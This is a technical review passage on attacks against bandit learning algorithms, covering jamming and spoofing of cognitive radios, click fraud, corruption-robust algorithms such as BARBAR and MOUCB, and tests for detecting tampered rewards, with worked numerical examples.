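One worked example has two channels and two slots, and a free slot carries 100 bits. The band is busy with probability 4/5, in which case channel 1 is free 10 per cent of the time and channel 2 is never free. The band is quiet with probability 1/5, in which case channel 1 is free 80 per cent of the time and channel 2 is always free. On average, channel 1 is free 24 per cent of the time and channel 2 is free 20 per cent, so a radio that did not use the result of the first slot would choose channel 1 twice and send 48 bits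 on average. The best plan sends 50.4 bits on average. It also starts with channel 1 but switches to channel 2 only if channel 1 was free, because that result raises the probability of a quiet band from 1/5 to 2/3.

The computation needed to find the exact best plan grows exponentially with the number of slots, so Lai and colleagues also give a simpler rule. It scores each channel separately, as UCB does, and comes close to the best possible result in long runs. They assume the radio's tests are never wrong.

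*A Context Augmented Multi-Play Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm for Fast Channel Allocation* (Li, Li et al., 2026) studies a base station that assigns five of ten channels to five secondary users. The channels switch between good and bad states even when nobody is using them, and the learner uses measurements related to noise as context. In simulations of 100,000 steps, the paper's two contextual versions of UCB had lower regret than methods that did not account for the noise.

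Li and colleagues also write that networks for 5G phones, drones and connected devices already use this kind of spectrum sharing, but this doesn't establish that those networks use bandit algorithms to choose channels. Guan, Ji and colleagues (2020) used real radios in a laboratory for *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack*. Four of the seven authors worked at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, which suggests military interest but not use in the field. The other studies discussed here rely on theory and simulation.

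### Jamming, imitation and false reports

| Threat | What the attacker does | What the learner records |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | transmits noise over the radio's signal | a weak or failed transmission, which really happened |
| Imitation of a primary user | transmits a signal that resembles a licensed one | an occupied channel, although no licensed user is there |
| False sensing reports | sends invented readings to radios that share their measurements | whatever the attacker reports |

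A jammer has to drown out the radio's signal at the receiver, whereas an attacker imitating a licensed user only has to be convincing. A secondary user that follows the rules will then leave a channel that would have carried its data. Both attacks can only make a channel look worse, but false reports can also make an occupied channel look free, which would lead secondary users to interfere with a licensed user.

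Suppose ten radios pool their readings to choose between channel A, which is free 80 per cent of the time, and channel B, which is free 60 per cent of the time. If three radios always report that A is occupied, averaging the reports gives 56 per cent for A, and the group moves to B. A majority vote in each slot would prevent this, provided the other seven radios measure accurately.

Jamming differs from most of the attacks in earlier sections because the radio receives accurate feedback. A jammed channel is bad, so a radio that leaves it has learned correctly. The harm comes if the radio keeps avoiding the channel after the jamming has stopped.

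Suppose transmissions succeed 90 per cent of the time on channel A and 60 per cent on channel B, and a new radio tries each channel ten times. A jammer blocks all ten attempts on A, about nine of which would have succeeded, and then leaves. A radio that always uses the channel with the best average success rate will stay on B permanently, losing 0.3 transmissions per slot. After 30 slots, this loss exceeds the loss from the jamming itself. UCB1 would try A again after about 65 more slots on B, but would then need about 20 undisturbed attempts to raise A's average to B's.

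A jammer can also steer a radio onto a particular channel, perhaps one that is easy to monitor, by jamming its transmissions on every other channel. This is the reward-lowering attack of Jun and colleagues carried out over the air, except that the jammer can't push the reward below that of a failed transmission. The jammer must either detect which channel the radio has chosen quickly enough to interfere, or jam all the other channels continuously.

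### A test with real radios

In Guan and colleagues' experiment, a receiver chose one of five channels, sent its choice to the transmitter over a separate link, and measured the received signal. The reward was the ratio of the signal to interference and noise in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. Another radio added a different amount of background noise to each channel, giving average ratios of 41, 37, 35, 31 and 28 dB.

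A jammer attacked each round with probability 0.125 in one experiment and 0.3 in the other. Guan and colleagues give the loss in an attacked round as 40 dB, a factor of 10,000. But the average ratios they report for attacked rounds, 5 to 10 dB, imply a smaller loss of 18 to 36 dB, depending on the channel. The equipment needed two seconds per round, so each run of 2,000 rounds took a little over an hour.

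The defence replaces each channel's average reward with its median, the middle value when the results are in order. Suppose a channel's signal ratio is 100 in eight slots and a jammer cuts it to 0.01 in two others. The mean is about 80, but the median is still 100. The mean falls further if the ratios are averaged in decibels, as they were in the experiment. Eight readings are then 20 dB and two are −20 dB, so the mean is 12 dB, equivalent to a ratio of about 16, while the median is still 20 dB.

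A median is reliable only when there are enough readings. If the jammer hits the radio's first attempt on the best channel, the median of that one reading is the jammed value. The uncertainty margin in Guan and colleagues' version of UCB is √(4 ln t / n), where t is the round and n is the number of attempts on the channel. After 2,000 rounds, the margin for a channel with one attempt is only 5.5 dB, too little to offset a 30 dB loss. A rule that relied on this margin alone would therefore effectively never return to that channel.

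Med-E-UCB also tries every channel on a schedule. With the settings used in the radio test, it tried each channel 22 times at the start and at least 31 times in total by the end. A jammer that hits 30 per cent of attempts has a 4 per cent chance of hitting at least half of a channel's first 22 and spoiling the median. If the channel were tried only once at the start, that chance would be 30 per cent. The scheduled attempts on the four worse channels take up about 6 per cent of the run.

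| Algorithm | Estimate for each channel | Exploration besides any UCB margin | Result in the radio test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | mean | none | failed to keep regret logarithmic |
| Epsilon-greedy | mean | random, shrinking over time | failed to keep regret logarithmic |
| RUCB-MAB | median | none | failed to keep regret logarithmic |
| med-E-UCB | median | scheduled | logarithmic regret, eventually using the best channel almost always |
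| med-epsilon-greedy | median | random, shrinking over time | logarithmic regret, eventually using the best channel almost always |

Guan and colleagues present these results as curves, without final regret figures. The failure of RUCB-MAB is the most informative result because it shows that using the median didn't help UCB without extra exploration.

The rules based on means probably failed because jamming made their data so erratic. The jammer seems to have covered the signal on whichever channel the radios were using, so it didn't single out the best one. If an attacked round gives 7.5 dB and 30 per cent of rounds are attacked, the two best channels average about 31 and 28 dB, still in the right order. But readings on the best channel have a standard deviation of about 15 dB instead of 1, so telling the two channels apart reliably would take more than 200 rounds on each. The median of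 the best channel falls only from 41 to about 40.4 dB, and the medians of the two channels still differ by 4 dB.

Guan and colleagues prove that regret stays logarithmic if the attack probability is below

Φ(Δ / 4σ) − ½

where Δ is the gap between the best channel and the next, σ is the standard deviation of the undisturbed readings, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The limit is a rate of attack, not a fixed total of falsification, so the number of attacks can keep growing with the run. For the radio test, the limit is 0.34, and both attack probabilities were below it. The proof also requires two constants in the algorithm to be at least 686, however, and the test used 4 for each. With the larger values, the scheduled attempts alone would have exceeded 2,000 rounds. The radio test is therefore evidence that the method can work in a short run,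 which the theorem doesn't cover.

In the simulations, ten arms had average rewards from 2 to 20, and the attacker subtracted up to 1,800 from the best arm's reward or added up to 1,800 to any other's. The theoretical limit on the attack probability in this case is 0.19, but the two median rules also succeeded at 0.3. Exp3 and a version of UCB designed to handle occasional extreme values both failed. The radio test is better evidence about cognitive radio, despite being 50 times shorter, because no jammer could produce the rewards used in the simulations.

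### When the median hides a real loss

Guan and colleagues calculate regret using only the quality the chosen channel would have without jamming, so a radio that stays on the best channel has zero regret even if a jammer ruins three in ten of its transmissions. This makes sense for falsified clicks, which leave the true reward unchanged, but a jammed transmission loses data.

Suppose channel A has a signal ratio of 100 in eight slots out of ten and 0.01 in the other two, which are jammed, while channel B has a ratio of 90 in all ten. A has the higher median, 100 to 90, but B has the higher mean, 90 to 80. If the radio needs a ratio of at least 10 to deliver a packet, A delivers eight packets and B delivers ten. B is the better choice while the jamming continues, but A's median would still be 100 even if the jammer hit it in four slots out of ten. Once the jamming stops, A is slightly better.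 The better estimate for the radio therefore depends on whether the jamming will last, which can't be determined from past readings alone.

The median is of little use when the reward is 0 or 1, as in Lai and colleagues' model. A channel that is free 60 per cent of the time and one that is free 90 per cent of the time both have a median of 1. Nearly every ad, article or headline has a median click reward of 0. An operator could use the medians of hourly click rates instead, but an attacker could then distort a whole hour's rate with a burst of false clicks.

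### An early analysis of misled radios

*Security of Spectrum Learning in Cognitive Radios* (Bahrak and Park, 2013) analyzes how a jammer could mislead a radio that learns which channels to use. Bahrak and Park believe this is the first such analysis. In their main example, a free channel stays free in the next slot with probability 0.9, and an occupied one becomes free with probability 0.2. The radio knows these probabilities from an earlier period without attacks. It stays on a channel until a transmission fails, then moves to the channel most likely to be free.

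When a jammer blocks a transmission, the radio infers that a primary user has returned. It estimates a 0.2 probability that the channel will be free in the next slot, but the true probability is 0.9. The error shrinks by 30 per cent in each slot that the radio spends on other channels, because both probabilities move towards the long-run average of 0.67. One false alarm therefore has little effect after about ten slots. If a radio had to learn the probabilities from its own results, its estimates could remain wrong for much longer.

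The jammer in this study has the same limited battery as the radio and can attack one channel at a time. It must also weigh the damage it does against the risk of detection, because a monitor that counts failed transmissions needs fewer observations to detect heavy jamming than light jamming.

Bahrak and Park propose that the radio choose its next channel partly at random, favouring channels that are likely to be free. In their calculations for two channels, this delivered more data than the ordinary rule of always choosing the channel most likely to be free, provided the jammer attacked in more than about a tenth of slots. In simulations with ten channels, the randomised rule lost hardly any data even when the jammer attacked in half of all slots. Without a jammer, it did worse than the ordinary rule.

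The simulated radios chose channels almost entirely at random. With the setting Bahrak and Park used, a channel with the highest possible chance of being free was only 1.26 times as likely to be picked as one with the lowest. Their proof that a randomised rule wins against every jamming strategy applies only when the jammer attacks often. With the probabilities above, the jammer would have to attack in more than 76 per cent of slots when there are four channels and more than 72 per cent when there are ten.

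### Jammers that react and learn

A bandit algorithm assumes that its choice in one slot doesn't affect the state of the channels in the next. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this assumption fails when a jammer responds to the transmitter. They use reinforcement learning, which also accounts for how an action changes later conditions.

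In one study, a jammer listens for a signal and transmits noise when the signal is stronger than a threshold. It raises the threshold after jamming, to save energy, and lowers it after a quiet slot. The transmitter cannot observe the threshold but detects after each slot whether it was jammed. In simulations with one channel, the transmitter learned to keep its power just low enough to avoid detection. When the jammer moved closer, successful attacks rose sharply, then fell as the transmitter reduced its power.

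Over 20,000 training episodes, the learner's total reward was 36,552 when the jammer measured signals perfectly, compared with 429 for a transmitter that always used full power. Full power is the worst setting against a jammer that reacts to strong signals, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of learning. By the study's formulas, a transmitter fixed at 19 per cent of full power would never have set off the jammer and would have earned a total reward of about 30,700. However, its operator would have needed to know the jammer's threshold to choose that setting, while the learner found a suitable power level on its own.

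With two channels, the learner's total was 43,737, compared with 22,195 for a transmitter that changed channel periodically but kept its other settings fixed. The jammer stayed on the same channel with probability 0.8 after a hit and switched with probability 0.8 after a miss. A transmitter that switched channels in every slot would therefore have been on the jammer's channel only about one time in five, but this would stop working once the jammer detected the pattern.

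Abdolkhani and Hamouda simulate a jammer that looks for patterns. Both sides learn by trial and error, and the jammer is rewarded whenever the secondary user's data rate falls. The user chooses among five channels, sets its transmission power, and can wait and recharge its battery instead of transmitting. After training, the user chose the jammed channel in about 2.5 per cent of its attempts, compared with the 20 per cent expected if both sides picked channels independently at random. The trained jammer did more damage than one that picked channels at random, so testing a defence only against random jammers could make it look better than it is.

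The low rate may be partly due to the user's inputs, which include an indicator of the jammer's activity in the current slot. A real radio might not be able to measure this before transmitting. Like Sagduyu and colleagues, Abdolkhani and Hamouda report no hardware tests.

### What random hopping gains and costs

Choosing channels at random helps a radio against a jammer that predicts which channel it will use. Suppose transmissions succeed 90 per cent of the time on channel A and 60 per cent on channel B, and a jammer can block one channel per slot. If the radio always uses A, a jammer that knows this can block every transmission. If the radio chooses at random in each slot, using A 40 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent, it succeeds in 36 per cent of slots whichever channel the jammer blocks. Without a jammer, the random rule succeeds in only 72 per cent of slots, compared with 90 per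 cent for always using A.

Hopping at random lowers a radio's success rate less when there are many good channels. If ten channels each succeed 90 per cent of the time, a radio that hops among them at random succeeds in 90 per cent of slots when there is no jammer and 81 per cent when a jammer blocks one channel.

In *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers*, Chen and Zhou (2026) measure this trade-off in simulations with 12 channels, one of which is jammed in each slot. Their method, D-PACT, combines a learner that shares data across all channel conditions with one that fits a separate model for each range of conditions. It can account for the risk of jamming when it weighs the learners against each other. It can also cap that risk by making the smallest change to the channel probabilities that brings the expected hit rate within the limit.

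Suppose a radio plans to use one channel 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and the jammer will hit them with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05 respectively. The expected hit rate is 13 per cent. To reduce this to 10 per cent, the radio has to use each channel half the time.

| Rule | Data delivered (megabits per second) | Slots in which the jammer hit the radio |
|---|---|---|
| Existing contextual learner | 3.24 | 17.2% |
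| D-PACT, weighing risk but without a cap | 3.24 | 13.4% |
| D-PACT, capped at 11% | 3.10 | 10.8% |
| D-PACT, capped at 8.5% | 2.66 | 8.5% |

The first reduction in hits involved almost no loss of data, because the two learners delivered about the same amount and one was harder to predict. After that, the losses rose steeply. The 11 per cent cap reduced the data delivered by about 4 per cent, and the 8.5 per cent cap reduced it by about 18 per cent. Even completely random hopping would only lower the hit rate to 1 in 12, or 8.3 per cent.

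These results depend on the radio knowing the probability that the jammer will attack each channel. If its estimates are wrong by up to two percentage points, the true hit rate can exceed the cap by two points. The results also assume that the jammer commits to its attack before the radio chooses a channel. Random hopping gives much less protection against a jammer that can scan the whole band, find the signal and attack within the same slot. Chen and Zhou leave tests on software-defined radios to future work.

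An operator often can't tell in advance whether a jammer is present. Zhou and Jiang (2015), in *Towards Optimal Adaptive Wireless Communications in Unknown Environments*, modify Exp3 to handle both cases. Their algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds when there is a jammer, which is the usual rate for hostile conditions, and only slightly faster than the logarithm of that number when there isn't. The guarantee for the jammer-free case still holds if occasional disturbances shrink the gap between the best channel and the others by no more than half on average.

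In Chen and Zhou's simulations, a version of this algorithm suffered about as few hits as D-PACT with the 11 per cent cap but delivered 0.67 megabits per second less. It was probably slower partly because it learns only from its own results, whereas D-PACT also uses measurements of every channel's condition and the forecast of where the jammer will strike.

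## Learning algorithms built to withstand false feedback

Some defences suit particular applications, such as median estimates for radios, click filters for advertising and cautious product rankings for online shops. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) looked for a general bandit algorithm whose regret rises only gradually with the amount of false feedback. One of their examples of false feedback is a bot that repeatedly triggers a rival's ad and never clicks it.

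In their model, rewards lie between 0 and 1. The attacker knows how likely the learner is to choose each arm, but must decide on any changes to the rewards before the learner chooses. The size of the attack, C, is the largest change the attacker makes to any arm's reward in each round, summed over all rounds.

### Learners at different speeds

Lykouris and colleagues start from active arm elimination, a rule that tries the arms in turn and drops an arm once its average reward is clearly below another's. An attacker who falsifies the early results can get the best arm dropped, and the learner never tries it again.

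An operator who knows C can prevent this with wider margins for uncertainty. False feedback totalling C can move an average over n displays by at most C/n, so the margin becomes

√(ln(2KT/δ) / n) + C/n

where K is the number of arms and δ is the accepted risk of failure. Suppose two arms have average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, the horizon is a million rounds and δ is 0.05. Without the extra term, the rule drops the worse arm after about 1,800 displays of each. With an allowance for C = 1,000 it takes about 15,300, even if nobody attacks.

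To avoid this delay, Lykouris and colleagues run two learners at once. The fast one uses ordinary margins, while the slow one uses slightly wider margins and chooses the arm in one round out of C, picked at random. If the slow learner drops an arm, the fast one must drop it too.

The attacker can't tell in advance which rounds the slow learner will get. Each unit of false feedback reaches it with probability 1/C, so an attack of C units delivers about one unit on average. With 95 per cent probability, the slow learner receives no more than six units while it is still comparing arms. It also takes about C times as long as the fast learner to collect the same amount of evidence, and an attack of limited size runs out in the meantime.

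In the example above, let C be 100. The fast learner alternates between the arms, so an attacker can predict its choices and report 0 for the better arm and 1 for the worse. After 79 displays of each arm and about 95 units of falsification, the fast learner drops the better arm. The slow learner gets only one or two of those rounds. It needs about 5,400 rounds of its own to establish which arm is worse, and collecting them takes about 540,000 rounds in all. Until then the site shows the worse arm nearly every time and loses about 107,000 units of reward, more than 1,100 for each unit of falsification.

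If the operator doesn't know the size of the attack, C, the full algorithm runs about log₂ T learners over T rounds, or 20 for a million rounds, each used half as often as the one before. One of them is used rarely enough to receive only about one unit of the attack, whatever its size. The resulting bound multiplies the algorithm's regret without an attack by C. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) extends the method to choices on a continuous scale, such as a price.

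### Epochs instead of elimination

A year later, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced this multiplication with an addition. Their algorithm is called BARBAR, which stands for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It never drops an arm. It works in epochs that get longer and longer, and each epoch has four steps:

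1. The algorithm starts with an estimate of the gap between each arm and the best one. In the first epoch, every gap is set to 1.
2. It plans λ / gap² displays for each arm, where λ is a constant, and picks arms at random in those proportions.
3. It computes each arm's average reward from this epoch alone. From each average it subtracts a sixteenth of the arm's old gap, and the highest result becomes the benchmark. An arm's new gap is the benchmark minus the arm's average, or 2^(−m) after epoch m if that is larger.
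4. It keeps the new gaps and discards the epoch's results.

The table follows the two arms from the example and assumes that every average is exactly right. Its unit is a block of λ displays.

| Epoch | Blocks for the better arm | Blocks for the worse arm | Worse arm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 4 | 64 | 29 | 31% |
| 5 | 256 | 27 | 10% |
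| 6 | 1,024 | 26 | 2% |

Suppose an attacker swaps the two arms' averages throughout epoch 5. BARBAR then gives the worse arm 97 per cent of epoch 6. The better arm still gets 28 blocks. If the attack has stopped, these are enough to correct its estimate, and it gets over 99 per cent of epoch 7. The attacker shifts the averages by 0.2 for 283 blocks, and the site loses 0.2 per display for about 1,000 blocks, or about 3.5 units of reward for each unit of falsification.

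In general, the regret is at most of the order of

K × C + (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + …) × ln T × ln(K ln T / δ)

with one Δ for each inferior arm. The factor K reflects a real weakness of the algorithm. If one arm is good and the rest are worthless, an attacker who spoils a whole epoch makes them all look equal, and each worthless arm then gets as many displays as the good one.

No algorithm can bring the loss below the order of C. If two arms always pay 1 and 0, and an attacker swaps their rewards at random in half of the first 2C rounds, those rounds contain no information about which arm is better. Gupta and colleagues left open whether some algorithm could avoid the factor K in general, but they removed it in special cases, such as when the operator knows C or when the attack occurs only at the start. In the second case, restarting an ordinary elimination rule from scratch each time the number of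 rounds doubles is enough.

### What the guarantee costs an attacker

Suppose the target arm is worse than the best arm by Δ, and an attacker gets the learner to choose it almost every time. The regret is then about Δ × T. If the algorithm guarantees that regret exceeds the total corruption C by at most a logarithmic term, C must be at least about Δ × T, so it has to grow in proportion to the traffic. Against ordinary UCB, it only has to grow with ln T.

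With a million displays and a gap of 0.01, the attacker needs about 10,000 false clicks if the constants are set to one and the logarithmic term is left out. That is half the number of real clicks the best ad would get if it were shown every time and had a click-through rate of 2 per cent. With a hundred million displays, the attacker needs a million false clicks. Under the 2018 guarantee, which divides C by the gap, the same calculation gives only 100 false clicks for a million displays.

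The model covers click fraud by a bot that clicks only the target ad. The bot sees each ad before it decides whether to click, but it follows a plan fixed in advance. Each fake visit, even one without a click, can add up to one unit to C.

Steady click fraud would also need about ten thousand fake visits, or 1 per cent of the traffic, against a rule that simply compares averages. A robust algorithm therefore rules out low-effort attacks, such as a burst of false feedback at the start, and leaves the attacker having to run a sustained campaign.

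The real constants change these figures a great deal. With ten ads, the factor K reduces the false feedback an attacker needs from 10,000 to 1,000. The logarithmic term matters even more, because the proof sets λ to 1,024 × ln(8K log₂ T / δ), which is about 9,000 for two arms and a million rounds. With a gap of 0.01, BARBAR would split all million displays evenly, so the target ad would get half of them without any attack. The algorithm would begin to favour the better ad only after about 100 million displays. By the usual two-standard-deviation test, about 1,200 displays of each ad are enough to distinguish a 2 per cent rate from a 1 per cent rate.

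Even with the large gap of 0.2 in the earlier example and no attack, BARBAR would show the worse arm about 385,000 times in a million rounds, compared with 1,800 for ordinary elimination, partly because it keeps discarding honest feedback. An operator could choose a much smaller λ, but the proof would no longer apply.

### Attackers who see the choice first

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) calls an attacker "weak" if it must commit to its corruption before the learner chooses and "strong" if it can wait until after the choice. Jun and colleagues' attacker is strong, so the guarantees above don't cover it. In BARBAR's sixth epoch, after the attack, the better arm gets 28 of 1,052 blocks. To keep that arm looking bad, a weak attacker has to falsify its reward in all 1,052 blocks, while a strong one can falsify it only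 in those 28.

In 2022, He and colleagues presented a method for defending linear contextual bandits against strong attackers. Di and Gu describe it as weighting each record according to its uncertainty. A record from an unusual user gets less weight because it could otherwise change the model a lot. But honest records from unusual users also lose weight, so the system learns their tastes more slowly.

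Up to logarithmic factors, this method's regret over T rounds is at most on the order of d√T + dC, where d is the number of features and C is the total corruption. With Yahoo's six features, a million rounds and constants set to one, the bound is 6,000 + 6C. An attacker then needs only about 670 units of corruption to cause a regret of 10,000, or 0.01 per round. Causing the same regret per round over a hundred million rounds takes about 157,000 units.

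Di and Gu's own algorithm is for linear problems in which the true rewards may also change arbitrarily from round to round. Algorithms for such problems usually divide each reward by the probability of the choice, as MSN's system did, so a false reward has the most influence when the learner picks an arm it rarely chooses. A strong attacker can wait for the rounds when this happens. Di and Gu limit each record's influence in a way that doesn't depend on this probability. For K arms, the algorithm's regret is of the order of √(dT ln K) + dC, again ignoring logarithmic factors, and the dC term is the best possible. The operator must know both C and T in advance. If the choices form a continuous range, the computation required grows exponentially with d.

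*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) presents a method that handles both false feedback and noise that occasionally produces extreme values, as in financial data. The method penalises small prediction errors by their square but large ones only in proportion to their size, so a single extreme value can't dominate the model. It also gives less weight to records that an attacker could exploit. An earlier method for both problems solved an optimisation over all past data in every round, whereas this one does the same small amount of computation each round.

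If the noise has finite variance, Tani and Futami's bound has the same order as He and colleagues'. With heavier noise, false feedback does more damage. In one case the theory covers, the dC term is multiplied by T^(1/6), so over a million rounds each unit of false feedback counts ten times as much. The main theorem assumes that the operator knows C and a limit on the noise. Tani and Futami also claim sublinear regret when the operator knows neither.

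### Swapped actions

An attacker who swaps the learner's choice for another arm doesn't fit these models, because the rewards are genuine. Liu and Lai designed a separate defence, maximum offset UCB (MOUCB). If the attacker makes at most A swaps, the average reward of an arm displayed N times can be off by at most A/N times the difference between the true means of the best and worst arms. MOUCB adds an allowance for this error to each arm's usual margin. Those means are unknown, so it uses a generous estimate of the difference based on the averages so far.

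The rule works only if A is known in advance, and its regret grows in proportion to A or ln T, whichever is larger. Liu and Lai simulated ten arms over ten million rounds, setting the rule's allowance at 3,000 swaps and limiting the attacker to 2,000. MOUCB chose the best arm almost as often as ordinary UCB does without an attack, even when the attacker knew which arm was worst. Ordinary UCB's regret grew linearly under the same attacks.

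MOUCB begins by showing every arm 2A times, which took 60,000 rounds in this simulation. That is 0.6 per cent of ten million rounds, but would be 60 per cent of a 100,000-round run.

| Method | May the attacker see the choice first? | Must the operator know the budget? | Regret added by an attack, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider margins (Lykouris and colleagues) | no | yes | C |
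| Many learners (Lykouris and colleagues) | no | no | K × C / Δ for each inferior arm |
| BARBAR (Gupta and colleagues) | no | no | K × C |
| MOUCB (Liu and Lai) | yes | yes | A for each inferior arm |
| Di and Gu | yes | yes, and the horizon | d × C |
| Tani and Futami, finite variance | yes | yes, for the main theorem | d × C |

The guarantee no longer holds if the operator sets the budget too low, but setting it too high reduces the reward in every run. Even without an attack, the algorithm with wider margins in the two-arm example loses about 360 units of reward with no allowance, 3,100 with an allowance for 1,000 and 23,000 with an allowance for 10,000.

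### Fair treatment of equal arms

Low regret doesn't prevent favouritism between equally good arms, as Ma and Zhou's example of two equally popular products illustrates. In *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, Zhang and Wang (2026) prevent it by requiring that one arm have a higher chance of selection than another only if its true expected reward is higher for the same kind of user. Products with the same expected reward for that kind of user must therefore have the same chance of selection.

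Zhang and Wang prove that an attacker can cause unfair choices in a fixed share of rounds without changing how fast regret grows, using a budget that hardly grows with the number of rounds. An operator who monitors only total clicks could miss the attack. Zhang and Wang's algorithm favours an arm only once the evidence for it is strong enough, and a robust version also allows for false rewards when judging that evidence.

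Fairness slows learning because the system has to keep choosing at random between two arms until it can establish which is better. For linear rewards, this raises the best achievable regret from the order of ln T to the order of (ln T)². At a million rounds, ln T is about 14 and (ln T)² is about 191. An attack adds a term of the order of C to the regret. The operator has to set the robust version's exploration and evidence thresholds according to how much manipulation it expects. Zhang and Wang ran their tests on simulations and real wine-quality data, and generated the rewards and attacks themselves.

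### Checking a sample of the feedback

An operator who can check some of the feedback against a source the attacker can't control doesn't need to guess the attacker's budget. Suppose an ad network picks 1,200 displays of each of two ads at random and verifies whether a real person saw and clicked the ad each time. If it ranks the ads by these 2,400 records alone, false clicks on the rest of its million displays don't affect the ranking.

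The network would also have to check displays that got no click. An ad with a 2 per cent click rate gets only about 24 clicks in 1,200 displays. Checking those 24 would expose false clicks, but not fake visitors who load the ad and ignore it. Proving that a visitor who did nothing was a real person is likely to be harder than checking a click.

Purchases are easier to verify because someone has paid, but they are rare. If one click in 50 leads to a purchase, the two ads' purchase rates are 0.04 and 0.02 per cent, and telling them apart takes about 60,000 displays of each instead of 1,200. A news site also has to repeat its checks for every new article, so 20 new articles an hour, at 1,200 checks each, would require 24,000 checks an hour.

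### Statistical tests for tampering

Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, test the rewards for tampering. Their test puts an interval around an arm's average reward after every display, using the same β as Jun and colleagues' attacker. If nobody has interfered, the arm's true mean probably lies inside all of these intervals. The test raises an alarm when the intervals have no value in common, and its risk of a false alarm over the whole run is at most δ.

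The 2018 attack can trigger this test immediately. The attacker lowers the rival's average from 0.6 to 0.3 with one falsified reward after ten displays. With two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.025, the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.74 before that reward and from 0.16 to 0.44 after it. These intervals don't overlap, so the test alerts the operator. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, Wang and colleagues found that the test usually caught this attack.

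The test compares an arm's record only with its own past. If an attacker falsifies the rewards consistently from the first display, the record looks like that of an arm that was always worse. For UCB and epsilon-greedy, Wang and colleagues prove that an attack making only small total changes to the rewards is unlikely to succeed undetected if the first reward the learner receives exceeds the target's true mean by more than the value of β at one display. If the first reward is below that threshold, an attack can succeed without raising an alarm. They also construct learners that choose more randomly, against which an undetected attack almost always succeeds.

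With clicks, the first reward can never be that high, because a reward can't exceed 1 and β is 1.6 after one display (for three headlines, σ = ½ and δ = 0.05). After 2,734 displays, β is still about 0.06. Upworthy's third headline had a click rate of 1.24 per cent, well below that margin, so an attacker who deleted all its clicks from then on would not set off an alarm for a very long time. A test with narrower margins for rare clicks would do better.

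The test also assumes that an arm's true mean stays constant. It belongs to a family of methods developed to check old rainfall records, where a sudden shift may mean that somebody moved the gauge. A headline that goes stale produces the same kind of shift, so on a news site many alarms could come from real changes in readers' interest.

Wang and colleagues do not specify what an operator should do after an alarm, though they mention restarting the estimates. A restart discards honest feedback along with false feedback, and it returns the learner to the early stage, when a few false records do the most damage. An attacker could set off alarms on purpose to force a restart.
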